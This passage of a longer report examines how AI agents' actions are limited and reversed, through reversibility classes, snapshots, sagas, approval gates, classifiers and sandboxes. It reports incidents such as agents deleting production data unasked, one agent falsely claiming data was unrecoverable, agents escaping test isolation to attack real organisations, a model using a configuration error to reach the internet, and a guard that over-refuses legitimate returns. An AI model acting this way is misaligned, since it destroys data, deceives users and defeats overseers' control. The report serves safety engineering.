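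| Delete rows from a database | R1: the agent saved the rows and may write them back | R4: no backup exists |
| Send an email to an outsider | R4 | R4 |
| Pay a supplier | R2: the supplier must refund the money at a known cost | R4: nobody can get the money back |
| Give someone access to a folder | R3 | R4: an outsider copied private files |

The database deletion would be R3 if a backup exists but an administrator has to restore it.

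The two schemes classify email differently. Zhai and colleagues call a sent email compensable because the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi put any intended delivery to an outsider in R4, since deleting the message doesn't make the reader forget it. The right classification depends on the kind of harm. A correction works well if the email gave the wrong time for a meeting, but doesn't help if it contained a patient's diagnosis. A "send email" tool can send both kinds of email, so an operator who must give it one label should choose R4.

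Zhai and colleagues list setting and unsetting a flag as reversible, which would probably include changing permissions, since access to a folder is technically a flag. Waghmare and Sufi place every change of access in R3 or higher. Their classification is better here, because withdrawing access takes a second but doesn't retrieve what someone copied while the folder was open.

A refund button is not enough to make a payment recoverable if the supplier can refuse the refund, or if the payment emptied an account and caused the next payment to fail. Waghmare and Sufi accept a compensation, such as a refund, only if its cost is bounded and known. All their classes also assume that the tool does what the agent requested, so the scheme does not cover a tool that deletes the wrong table by itself.

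### A test on 536 tools

Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools that agents can reach through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting language models to other software. They put the 333 that only read data in R0. Of the 203 that change something, they put 115 in R4 and only 31 in R1.

MCP lets a tool's developer mark it as read-only or destructive. Waghmare and Sufi could compare these marks with their own labels for 481 tools, and the marks put 118 of them in a different class than the labels did. Developers can't use any combination of the marks to show that an action is compensable. Using the marks instead of the labels would change the approval rule for 61 tools, and 20 of those would run without approval even though their labels require it.

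The labels themselves are uncertain. A reviewer rated 148 tools and matched the existing label for 75 of them, or 51 percent. He chose a more severe class for 67 and a milder one for six. The disagreement was concentrated in the middle of the scale:

| Existing label | Tools rated | Reviewer agreed |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | 34 | 28 |
| R1 | 31 | 1 |
| R2 | 16 | 5 |
| R3 | 33 | 11 |
| R4 | 34 | 30 |

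The sample deliberately included every tool in R1 and R2. If the results were weighted to match all 536 tools, agreement would be about 74 percent. But R1 is the only class of changes that an agent may make without asking, and the reviewer accepted one label in 31 in that class. An operator could rely on the scheme to identify tools that only read, but this evidence does not yet justify relying on it to identify changes that an agent can safely make without asking.

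Waghmare and Sufi also replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs from two public benchmarks and counted where their software would have paused for approval. In 949 of the runs, the benchmark's designers had planted hostile instructions in material that the agent read. The attack succeeded in 47, and in 29 of these the researchers could tie the success to a particular action. They compared three rules:

| Rule | Attack actions stopped, of 29 | Pauses in 1,209 harmless runs |
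|---|---|---|
| Ask only before high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask before anything that writes | 18 | 1,895 |
| Reversibility Classes with a session guard | 29 | 1,904 |

The *session guard* records whether the agent has already read data. If it has, the guard treats any later call that could carry data outside as an R4 disclosure, unless the destination is on an approved list. These calls include web visits, because a web address can contain data. All 11 extra attack actions depended on this treatment of web visits. Counting web visits as ordinary reading brought the result back down from 29 out of 29 to 18. The full result is therefore evidence for watching web requests, and a simple read/write rule with the same check might have done as well.

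Contrary to the researchers' hopes, the classes did not reduce interruptions. The session guard and the simple write rule would each have paused about 1.6 times per harmless run. Under the guard, only 119 of the 770 harmless runs that originally succeeded would have finished without a pause. Saving a copy before each eligible file change removed just one pause from the harmless runs, partly because most of the benchmark tasks involve customer service rather than private files.

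The preprint's evidence is thin and comes from one small group. Its two authors work at Two Much Labs in Singapore, and one wrote the specification and the software under test. AI tools helped draft the labels, and the other author reviewed them, approving AI-proposed ratings in batches for 139 of the 148 tools. All the recorded runs came from a single model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is well over a year old. Nobody ran an agent with the guard switched on, so the replay can't show whether users would have refused the bad actions or what the agents would have done next. Waghmare and Sufi state most of these limits and do not claim that the scheme reduces harm in practice.

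### Snapshots that erase later work

A *snapshot* is a copy of some state that an operator can restore later. Restoring one undoes an agent's edit to a file when nobody else has changed that file. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, this brought back the original file exactly.

They then let a colleague edit the file after the agent. In all eight test cases, restoring the snapshot removed both the agent's mistake and the colleague's work. The same happened in a database, where an agent created a table, somebody added a row, and the standard undo deleted the table and the new row. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so the undo would have passed a test that only compared the database with its starting state.

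The oddest result came from Git, which programmers use to record successive versions of their code. The documented way to undo the agent's recorded change is to step back one version. When a colleague had recorded a newer version in the meantime, this removed the colleague's version from the history and left the agent's in place, though the colleague's file survived on disk.

Software can protect work done after the agent's action in two ways. It can check whether anything has changed since that action and, if so, leave the recovery to a person. This preserves the later work but doesn't undo the mistake. Software can also use a *three-way merge*, which compares the saved version, the agent's version and the current one, and removes only what the agent changed. In the tests, this succeeded when the colleague had edited a different paragraph. When the agent and the colleague had edited the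 same line, the software left the decision to a person.

A snapshot becomes less useful the longer a mistake goes unnoticed, because restoring it also erases any edits others have made since. Suppose colleagues edit a shared file twice an hour on average, at random times. The chance that nobody has edited it since the agent did falls from 72 percent after ten minutes to 2 percent after two hours.

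Recovery can also depend on details an operator is unlikely to check. Waghmare and Sufi typed text into a simple web form, closed the browser tab and reopened it. In their set-up, Chromium and Firefox restored the unsaved text, but Safari did not. All three browsers lost unsaved text from a more elaborate editor. Any single label for "close tab" would therefore be wrong in some of these cases.

### Compensation in reverse order

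Snapshots can't undo a change on another company's computers. An agent that books a trip can't restore an airline's database, but it can cancel the ticket. In 1987, the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described a way to organise such cancellations and called it a *saga*.

A saga divides a long job into steps and pairs each step with a compensating action. If a step fails, the program runs the compensations for the completed steps, latest first. For example, if an agent books a flight and a hotel but then finds that no hire car is available, it cancels the hotel, then the flight. The traveller may lose a fee, but isn't left with a flight to a place where they can't get around.

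The order of the forward steps matters too. If the flight is non-refundable, the agent should reserve the hotel and the car first and buy the flight last, when nothing else can fail.

Compensations can fail. If each of five cancellations succeeds 98 percent of the time, independently of the others, all five succeed about 90 percent of the time. A person has to handle the remaining cases, so a saga needs a record of which compensations succeeded.

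Edward Chang and Longling Geng's *SagaLLM* (2025) applies the saga pattern to groups of language-model agents that plan together. Kang, Cho and colleagues report in *POLAR* (2026) that SagaLLM writes the compensating actions when it builds the workflow and runs them in reverse order after a failure. Because a language model writes these actions, they may be wrong in the same ways as the plan. SagaLLM adds a separate validation step, which helps only if it catches errors the planner missed.

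### Looking for the undo before acting

Kang and colleagues wanted an agent to find its way back before it acts. Their system, POLAR, uses a list in which a person has recorded how each tool's effects can be undone, and a description of the current state rebuilt from the database. When the agent proposes a change, POLAR searches the list for a sequence of actions that would reverse it and gives each one a score between 0 and 1:

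- An exact undo scores the list author's confidence in the entry, such as 0.99.
- A compensation scores that confidence multiplied by (1 − loss). With a confidence of 0.9 and a loss of 0.05, this is 0.855.
- A step that nobody can undo, or that affects outsiders, scores 0.

The whole sequence gets the score of its weakest step, and POLAR blocks the change if that score is below 0.80 or if it finds no complete sequence. One irreversible action is therefore enough to block a plan. Ten compensations at 0.855 also get the same score as one, although ten cancellation fees cost more than one.

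Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six language models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. The average task score rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. For the airline, it rose by 0.11 to 0.18 (on a scale from 0 to 1) for the four weaker models and fell for the two stronger ones. For the shop, it fell for five of the six models. The largest fall was from 0.455 to 0.213, for gpt-oss-120B.

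POLAR most often blocked returns and exchanges of delivered goods, which may explain the shop's results. These actions are hard to reverse, but customers are entitled to request them and don't want them reversed. A rule based only on reversibility therefore refuses much legitimate work. An approval gate would suit these cases better than refusal.

A further test also raises doubts about the airline gains. Kang and colleagues kept only exact undos on the list. The airline's list had none, so this version blocked nearly every change. It scored 0.087 higher than the unguarded agent, while the full system scored 0.080 higher. The weaker model may therefore have gained only from being blocked from changing bookings, with no benefit from the search for an undo.

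Kang and colleagues acknowledge this. They also note that the task score doesn't measure harm prevented, and that POLAR never runs the undo sequence to check that it works. POLAR does give a written reason for each refusal, which an operator can inspect and correct.

### Why restoring an agent can repeat a payment

Many *agent frameworks*, the software kits developers use to build agents, save the agent's state at intervals as a *checkpoint*. After a crash, the framework restores the latest checkpoint and the agent continues from there. The checkpoint holds the agent's record of the task but not the state of external systems such as a bank, so restoring it doesn't reverse a payment the agent has already made.

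*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang et al., 2026) describes an agent that pays Bob $500 and then crashes. The framework restores a checkpoint from before the payment, so the agent has no record of having paid and pays Bob again, for a total of $1,000.

Banks and online shops have a standard protection against duplicate payments. Each request carries a unique reference, and if the same reference arrives twice, the bank makes the payment only once. This works for an ordinary program, which sends an identical request when it retries. A language model writes the request anew and may generate a different reference, so the bank treats the two requests as separate payments. Setting the model to its least random mode doesn't fully prevent the problem, because small rounding differences in the hardware can still change its output.

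In tests with a simulated bank, Zheng and colleagues saw a duplicate payment in all ten trials where they restored a checkpoint and in none of the ten where they didn't. This shows that the restoration caused the duplicates, but ten trials with one model can't establish how often this would happen in real use. The researchers also found reports of repeated or stale effects in 12 agent frameworks and products.

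Zheng and colleagues propose keeping a log of irreversible actions outside the agent. After a restoration, a second language model compares each new request with the log. If the request means the same as an earlier one, the system returns the earlier answer without paying again. If it differs in substance, for example by naming a new recipient, the system blocks it until someone explicitly starts a new branch of the task. Zheng and colleagues have not built this system, and the second model could misjudge a request. When a payment belongs to a numbered invoice, a simpler remedy is for ordinary software to derive the payment reference from the invoice number, so that the language model never chooses the reference.

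The frameworks also differ in which steps they repeat when a workflow resumes. *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) tested five of them with scripted workflows and no language model. LangGraph did not repeat completed work after a pause for human approval but did repeat it after a crash. CrewAI repeated completed steps, although its documentation says it does not. No two frameworks behaved alike, so a developer who moves a safe workflow from one to another may make it unsafe without changing its logic.

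Khan found a related fault in approvals. When several processes resumed the same paused task at once, a single approval usually let each process run the action, so ten processes could make one approved payment ten times. Khan fixed this in tests by having a shared database mark the approval as used before anything ran. Khan works alone and had not yet released the test software, so other researchers still have to confirm the results.

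Restoring an agent to an earlier state may not help, even if it repeats no actions. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, most of which were answering research questions. Restoring the agents' own state would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agents would have followed again. These counts are uncertain because a language model made the judgements and was highly confident in fewer than half of them.

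In the same runs, the original mistake typically came about 18 percent of the way through, and the visible failure followed after roughly another two-thirds of the run. In a run of 100 steps, a checkpoint from step 80 would usually already contain the mistake, so an operator may have to restore a much earlier one. Doing so discards most of the run and does not undo anything the agents sent or paid after that checkpoint. In 72 percent of the runs, something on record contradicted the mistaken belief before the failure, but in most of those runs no agent acted on it.

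## Restricting what software agents may do, and where

An operator can restore an agent's own records after a mistake, but may be unable to restore data that the agent has deleted on another company's computers, so it is safer if the agent can't reach that data at all. Security engineers call this rule *least privilege*, meaning that a person or program should hold only the permissions its task needs. In April 2026 a small software company lost its main database for up to three days because an agent found a password that granted far more permissions than anyone there had realised.

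### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. It kept its data with a hosting company called Railway. The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* page dates the deletion to 24 April 2026, a Friday. The company's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, described the sequence a day later:

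1. An agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's *staging* environment, a copy of the system for testing. It ran in the code editor Cursor on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6.
2. The agent's credentials did not match, and it tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume on Railway. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It searched for an API token, a password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created this token to add and remove web domains, but the token also permitted deletions.
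4. The agent sent Railway a single deletion request. Railway deleted the volume at once without asking for confirmation. The volume held the live customer data, and the deletion took nine seconds.
5. Railway stored the volume's backups on the same volume, so they disappeared too. The newest backup that PocketOS could still use was three months old.

A different limit would have held at each point:

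| What happened | A limit that would have held |
|---|---|
| A task in staging affected live data | Separate accounts, with nothing in staging that can log in to the live system |
| The agent chose to delete a volume | An approval gate on deletions |
| It found a token in an unrelated file | Tokens kept where the agent can't read them, and set to expire |
| A token for web domains could delete data | A token limited to domain changes |
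| Railway deleted the volume at once | A delay during which the customer can cancel |
| The backups disappeared too | A recent copy elsewhere, which the token can't delete |

The first four limits would have prevented the deletion. The last two would have let PocketOS reverse it, at the cost of some downtime.

Crane writes that every Railway token has full powers. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Abdelwahab replies that customers can already limit a token to one workspace, project or environment. He concedes that the page for creating tokens didn't make the choice clear, and that the token in this case covered the whole account. But these options only limit where a token works. PocketOS needed the token for its web domains, presumably the live ones, so even a token confined to the live environment could probably have deleted the live volume. Crane is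 right to ask for tokens that can also be limited by operation.

According to Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026), the agent misinterpreted a command to "clean up unused resources". Crane's post mentions no such command, and Abdelwahab writes that nobody told the agent to delete a database, so the agent most likely acted without being asked.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This is weak evidence of what led to the request, because a language model composes such an explanation afterwards from the record of the conversation, though much of the press called it a confession. Other agents have behaved similarly. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which draws on the company's internal log of agent misbehaviour, describes an agent that encountered a login error and began searching configuration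 files for other tokens.

### How much of the data came back

On 27 April, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the restoration as "apparently in full", and Abdelwahab says the customer has "all their data" back. These accounts contradict Techzine's report that PocketOS could not fully recover the last few months of data, which was true when Crane wrote his post about 30 hours after the deletion. At that point, PocketOS was running on the three-month-old backup and Railway could not say whether it could recover the rest.

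PocketOS therefore probably recovered everything, or nearly everything. The claim that it recovered everything comes mainly from Railway, and nobody has published an independent check. But Crane had criticised Railway harshly two days earlier and would have had good reason to object if much was still missing.

Railway keeps "disaster backups" of every customer's data at another site. The deletion had also made PocketOS's backups look unavailable on the customer's screen, so Crane could not know that anything was left. A University of Cambridge guide distinguishes between everyday recovery, such as restoring data after an accidental deletion, and disaster recovery after the loss of a whole platform or data store. Customers can often do everyday recovery themselves, but PocketOS had lost that option and had to wait for Railway's engineers.

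The wait mattered because customers arrived on Saturday morning to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. The deletion turned out to be reversible, but not soon enough to make the failure recoverable for the firms that needed the data that day.

In July 2025, an agent made by the software company Replit deleted, without permission, a database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of a community for entrepreneurs. The agent then told him that nobody could restore it, which was false. Unlike PocketOS, which could see no way to recover, Lemkin got his data back from Replit's saved checkpoints, as IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* (2026) recounts. A user who believes a false statement like the agent's may stop looking for a way to restore the data, or may start rebuilding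 on top of it while it is still recoverable.

Replit has since made its agent search the company's documentation before it answers such questions. This should help, but the user still depends on the agent that made the mistake. It would be better for a person to know where the restore function is and to have tried it at least once.

### Why an instruction in a prompt is not an enforced limit

PocketOS had given its agent written safety rules. The agent later quoted one that forbade destructive Git commands unless the user asked for them. The request to Railway was not a Git command, so the rule didn't cover the action that did the damage.

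Better wording would have helped only partly. A language model receives its instructions as text and generates its next action from them together with the user's request, the files it has read and the results of its tools. An instruction makes some actions less likely, but no separate mechanism checks an action against the instruction before the action takes effect. Permissions do have such a check. Railway's server looks up what the token allows and refuses everything else, whatever text led to the request. Crane accurately describes system prompts as "advisory, not enforcing".

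A small chance of disobedience adds up. Suppose an agent is told not to delete volumes, and it obeys 999 times out of 1,000 when deleting one would be the quickest way to finish. Over 1,000 such occasions, the chance of at least one violation is about 63 percent. If the agent's token doesn't permit deleting volumes, the agent can delete one only if the server has a fault or it finds another token.

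Enforced limits sometimes fail. Crane cites a case from December 2025 in which a Cursor agent acknowledged a user's instruction, "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", then ran more commands. Someone at Cursor attributed the incident to a critical bug in the code that should have restricted the agent to planning. But engineers can find and fix such a bug and test the fix, while nobody can word a prompt so that a model always obeys it.

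Instructions are still worth writing because they reduce how often an agent runs into the enforced limits, and they can express wishes that no permission system can, such as avoiding a certain tone with an angry customer. They rank with signs and procedures in the order of remedies.

### Limits on place, authority and money

*Separate environments* limit where an agent can act, much as a mapped area limits where a robotaxi can drive. By default, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can write only to the folder it is working in and has no network access, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. The operating system enforces these limits on the commands the agent runs. In the cloud version, Codex removes any configured passwords before the agent starts work. This would not have removed the PocketOS token if somebody had left it in an ordinary project file, so the operator also has to search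 project files for credentials.

*Scoped and expiring credentials* limit what an agent can access and for how long. Railway offers agents a connection that uses short-lived tokens, doesn't store them on disk and covers only the projects that the user selects. Expiry protects against forgotten tokens like the one at PocketOS, but it does little against misuse of a current token. The deletion took about nine seconds, so even a token that expires after an hour would leave enough time for it.

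*Network limits* control which outside computers an agent can contact. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* advises developers to allow outbound traffic only to approved addresses. OpenAI (2026) says that in its own use of Codex, it permits expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. It also says its administrators can set rules that employees can't override. A list of approved addresses wouldn't have protected PocketOS if the agent needed Railway for legitimate work, because Railway would have been on the list.

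*Spending caps* need to limit the total as well as each payment. An agent capped at $50 per payment can still spend $10,000 in 200 payments. Boeing made the same mistake with MCAS when it limited each movement of the stabiliser but not the total movement.

*Delayed deletion* gives people time to notice a mistake. Railway's website already held deleted volumes for 48 hours, but its programming interface, which the agent used, deleted them immediately. Railway has since added the delay to the interface. But if an agent deletes a volume at 6 p.m. on a Friday, the deletion becomes final at 6 p.m. on Sunday, before staff who don't work weekends are back to notice it.

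The delay also covers only what Railway calls deletion. In May 2026, a Railway customer reported in *Production Data Loss* that they had accidentally replaced a database volume (muckenhammer-create, 2026). The reply on Railway's forum said that the 48 hours apply if the customer deleted the old volume, and indicated that wiping it is different. An agent that empties a database without deleting the volume may therefore bypass the protection.

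*Backups the agent can't reach* cover more of these cases. The operator keeps them under a separate account, and the agent's credentials can't delete or overwrite them. With a nightly backup, PocketOS would have lost at most a day of bookings instead of three months.

### What people do at an approval gate

An *approval gate* makes an action wait until a person or an independent check permits it. A Mondaq legal commentary on PocketOS lists the lack of one among the four failures behind the loss. Gates are easy to add, but there is now good evidence that people often approve requests without examining them.

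Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask the user before running most commands. Anthropic's engineers reported that users accepted 93 percent of these requests, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97 percent. Most of the commands are harmless, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But users reject 39 percent of the whole plans that Claude Code presents, so they seem to give a plan much more thought than a single command.

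An experiment gives firmer evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study and did not tell them what it was measuring. Partway through, the vendor replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 percent. Anthropic's *classifier*, a language model that judges each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. The published figures are enough to reconstruct the full result:

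| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Together, the classifier and the human testers blocked 943 commands (89.6 percent), about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone. The testers caught 5 percent of the commands that the classifier missed, compared with 15 percent of those it blocked. That 5 percent is only six commands, too few for a firm conclusion, but the testers and the classifier may tend to miss the same commands.

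Testers blocked about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after seeing 50 or more requests.

Anthropic sells the product that did well in this comparison. The testers were also working on code that wasn't theirs, in a test environment where a bad command couldn't harm them. The owner of a live database would probably read more carefully, but ownership alone is unlikely to close a 75-percentage-point gap.

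Users also turn on automatic approval more often as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on a February 2026 study by Anthropic, in which new users let Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions and experienced users did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent. They appear to move from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when needed. This works when a long task goes wrong slowly, but the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, which is too short for a user to notice and step in.

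By June 2026, almost half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance. Nearly all of these rules permitted practically any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with approval requests switched off.

The content of approval requests matters as much as their number. The agent's request to Railway identified the volume only by a long string of letters and digits, so a person asked to approve it might well have agreed. On an oil platform, the person who issues a permit needs to know the state of everything the job affects. A useful approval gate would have looked up the volume and shown that it held the live customer database and that the newest separate backup was three months old.

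### A classifier in place of the person

Anthropic's *auto mode* replaces most of these requests. Edits inside the project folder and actions that only read data go ahead without review. A fast filter checks the rest and is set to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the model reviews the action again with more careful reasoning. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's own explanations, so the agent can't argue for a bad command.

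In an early evaluation, the classifier blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees and missed 17 percent of 52 dangerous actions that agents had attempted in real sessions. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had consented to. For instance, it might treat a user's request to "clean up" a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history.

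Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 percent of sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of sessions in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and another language model graded the harm. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

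The main coding agents now have different starting settings:

| Product | Settings | Who reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | Auto mode by default since 14 August 2026 on individual and team plans | The classifier, then the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session |
| Codex (OpenAI) | Writing only in the current folder, no network | The user, when the agent needs to go further, or a reviewer model if the user chooses one |
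| Antigravity CLI (Google) | Review of tool use on, access outside the folder off, sandbox off | The user |

The Google entry is based on the settings shown in Google's tutorial *Hands-on with Antigravity CLI*, and other installations may differ. Anthropic announced on 22 October that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps the following week.

Codex relies mainly on a boundary and asks for approval to cross it, while Claude Code in auto mode uses a classifier to check actions one by one. A boundary is easier to test, and it holds even when a model misjudges an action. A classifier can catch a harmful command inside the boundary, where Codex wouldn't ask for approval. An operator with something valuable to lose should use both.

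Codex also always asks before using an outside tool that the tool's developer has marked as destructive. Such marks often differed from Waghmare and Sufi's labels, so Codex may not ask before using some tools when it should.

### Tests that reached real systems

Laboratories test how well their models can break into computers, so that they know how dangerous the models are. They run these tests in what should be an isolated copy of a network, but in 2026 several tests reached real organisations.

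In the largest known case, in July, OpenAI agents in a security test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11 to 13 July. OpenAI did not discover that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in, and taking a week to notice a violation leaves very little time for recovery.

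Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during tests that its staff had set up wrongly. Some of these tests took place as early as April. Harmful software from one model ran on 15 systems, according to *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026).

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found similar behaviour in agents from both companies. UA.News' *OpenAI cancels October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests*, citing Live Science, reports that agents took real actions without the researchers' authorisation in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious cases, an agent invented identities and tried to persuade a volunteer to accept harmful code into a public software project. The institute concluded that some tasks were difficult or impossible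 to complete as set up, and that some agents then looked for a way outside the intended limits. Testers can reduce this hazard by first checking that an agent can reach the goal by permitted means.

In the OpenAI and Anthropic tests, staff gave agents tasks that were safe only on a closed network, but the network wasn't closed. The test plan set isolation as an operating limit, but the agents were limited only by the barriers that actually worked. Before a dangerous test, staff can run a harmless program inside the test environment to see whether it can reach the outside world. They can also add a second barrier that doesn't share the first one's settings, and an alarm that stops the test when anything connects to an outside address. OpenAI's Codex guide similarly warns that some of Codex's address checks are only best effort, and that users who face a hostile network should also block traffic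 at a lower level.

Isolation can't prevent incidents like one in Australia, where the agent's task required the web. An OpenAI agent was researching public spending on health care when, on 18 June, it logged into a government statistics service and then gained access to three more government systems. The statistics service holds totals and is separate from the systems that hold individual claims. OpenAI told the Australian government about the incident almost three months later. The agent needed a rule, enforced outside the model, against logging in anywhere without permission.

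### Limits on who may use a model

GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model, is the first that OpenAI has placed at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that, with the right tools and access, such a model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full capabilities.

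This differs from most limits on persons. Pilots have to show skill because unskilled pilots are dangerous, but with a model that can break into computers, a skilled user with bad intentions is the greater danger. The company therefore has to check who the users are and what they want the model for, which are both harder to test than a pilot's skill.

Restricting which customers get access also wouldn't have prevented the July incidents, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's own staff were running those tests and would be on any list of authorised users. Their agents needed limits on where they could act, regardless of who was in charge of them.

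### Pauses and withdrawn releases

After an agent exceeds its envelope, the operator can narrow that envelope until it understands what went wrong. In September 2026, a research model at OpenAI used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* describes this as the company's second pause in three months. The pause covered the training, testing and other use of these models with tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

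OpenAI resumed training on 1 October without internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), published later that month. The company also resumed using the models internally that day, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. Unlike a pause, a ban on internet access during training is a lasting limit on where the models can act, and it addresses the failure directly.

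OpenAI had also set teams of agents to break out of their restricted environments, which tests a barrier much better than reading its settings does. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed before training resumed. Even so, METR and the safety research group Redwood Research announced on 22 October that an earlier pilot review had found several more weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has repaired all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs. By 22 October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

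In late September, OpenAI also cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its scope and authorisation, or report its own work well enough. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Bloomberg reports OpenAI's claims about the new model's performance and cost, but gives no measurement of how often the model exceeds its authority.

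Access to Astra has widened too. In August OpenAI was planning to stop supplying its models to Cursor, a coding tool SpaceX had bought, because OpenAI wasn't confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms of use. *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that on 2 December OpenAI agreed to keep supplying the tool, now called Grok Build, and to add the Astra models. The agreement includes stronger protections on how customers may use the models, but the article doesn't describe in any detail the protections or how OpenAI will check them.

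## How limits erode, and what evidence justifies widening them

An airline that asks for a longer diversion time and a company that gives an agent more permissions both accept that a hazard will remain. They argue that the operation is safe enough anyway, and the argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Engineers know how the operation can fail.
2. They know where the actual boundary lies.
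3. Someone, or some device, will notice the failure in time.
4. The fallback will not fail from the same cause.
5. The operator will stay inside the limits.
6. Therefore the remaining risk is tolerable.

### Objections to each step

Engineers know only the failures they have seen or imagined. Leveson argues that new technology creates new paths to losses, and that products now reach the market too quickly for anyone to find all of these paths beforehand. But a limit can protect against unforeseen failures if it preserves a fallback that works for many of them. For example, a nearby airport helps a crew after a fire, a medical emergency or an unforeseen fault. Engineers therefore don't always have to foresee a failure for a limit to protect against it, but the fallback won't help if the failure destroys it or develops too quickly for anyone to use it.

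One objection to the second premise is that engineers measure a boundary under particular conditions, and it moves when those conditions change. But they only need a limit that is certainly inside the boundary under all the conditions they permit, not the boundary's exact position. Claiming to have such a limit is more modest than claiming to know the exact boundary, but the claim is still often false.

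The third premise is weakest where a system has several layers of protection. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, points out that losing one layer has no immediate visible effect. For example, a boiler with two relief valves still runs normally when one has jammed. The remedy is to test each layer separately. If a valve jams at a random moment, the fault goes undiscovered for six months on average with a yearly test, and for about two weeks with a monthly one.

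Nobody can list every cause that a failure and its fallback might share, as Air Transat's crew and Waymo's remote staff learned. But engineers can test the fallback under the conditions the failure creates, and they can choose a fallback of a different kind, such as a backup held by another company.

Limits erode when operators break them and when organisations move them. Automatic enforcement addresses violations by operators, but people still set the limit that the machine enforces. Over the years, the premise that limits stay where they were set is probably the one that fails most often.

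Even if all five premises are true, the conclusion also depends on a judgement about how much risk is tolerable and to whom. The people who accept a risk are often not the ones exposed to it. A fair response is to state the tolerated failure rate in advance, so others can object, and then show evidence that the real rate is lower.

### Four relations between a limit and the boundary

The Flight Safety Foundation distinguishes two lines around an operation. Inside the inner line, nothing is going wrong yet. Between the two lines, something is moving steadily towards a loss, such as an aircraft getting closer and closer to a hillside, but the crew can still recover. The outer line is the actual boundary. A written limit can lie in four places:

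| Position of the written limit | Example | Result of obeying it |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the inner line | Speed limits for a stable approach, on a very long, dry runway with a strong headwind | Safe, with a buffer. Even a large excess of speed may end in a safe landing |
| On the inner line | A take-off rejected at V1, where calculation shows that the aircraft will stop 300 m before the runway ends | Safe, with no additional buffer |
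| Between the two lines | A slightly fast approach to a short, wet runway with a tailwind, each within its permitted value | More risk than the airline wants to take |
| Beyond the outer line | Lifting the nose at take-off, at an airport where all the environmental conditions are at their limits at once and the designers' assumptions no longer hold | Possibly no recovery |

The fourth case is hard to discover because most runways satisfy the designers' assumptions on most days. Thousands of uneventful take-offs elsewhere are no evidence about the one airport where those assumptions fail. An airline that discovers the problem can tighten a different limit, for example by reducing the permitted take-off weight.

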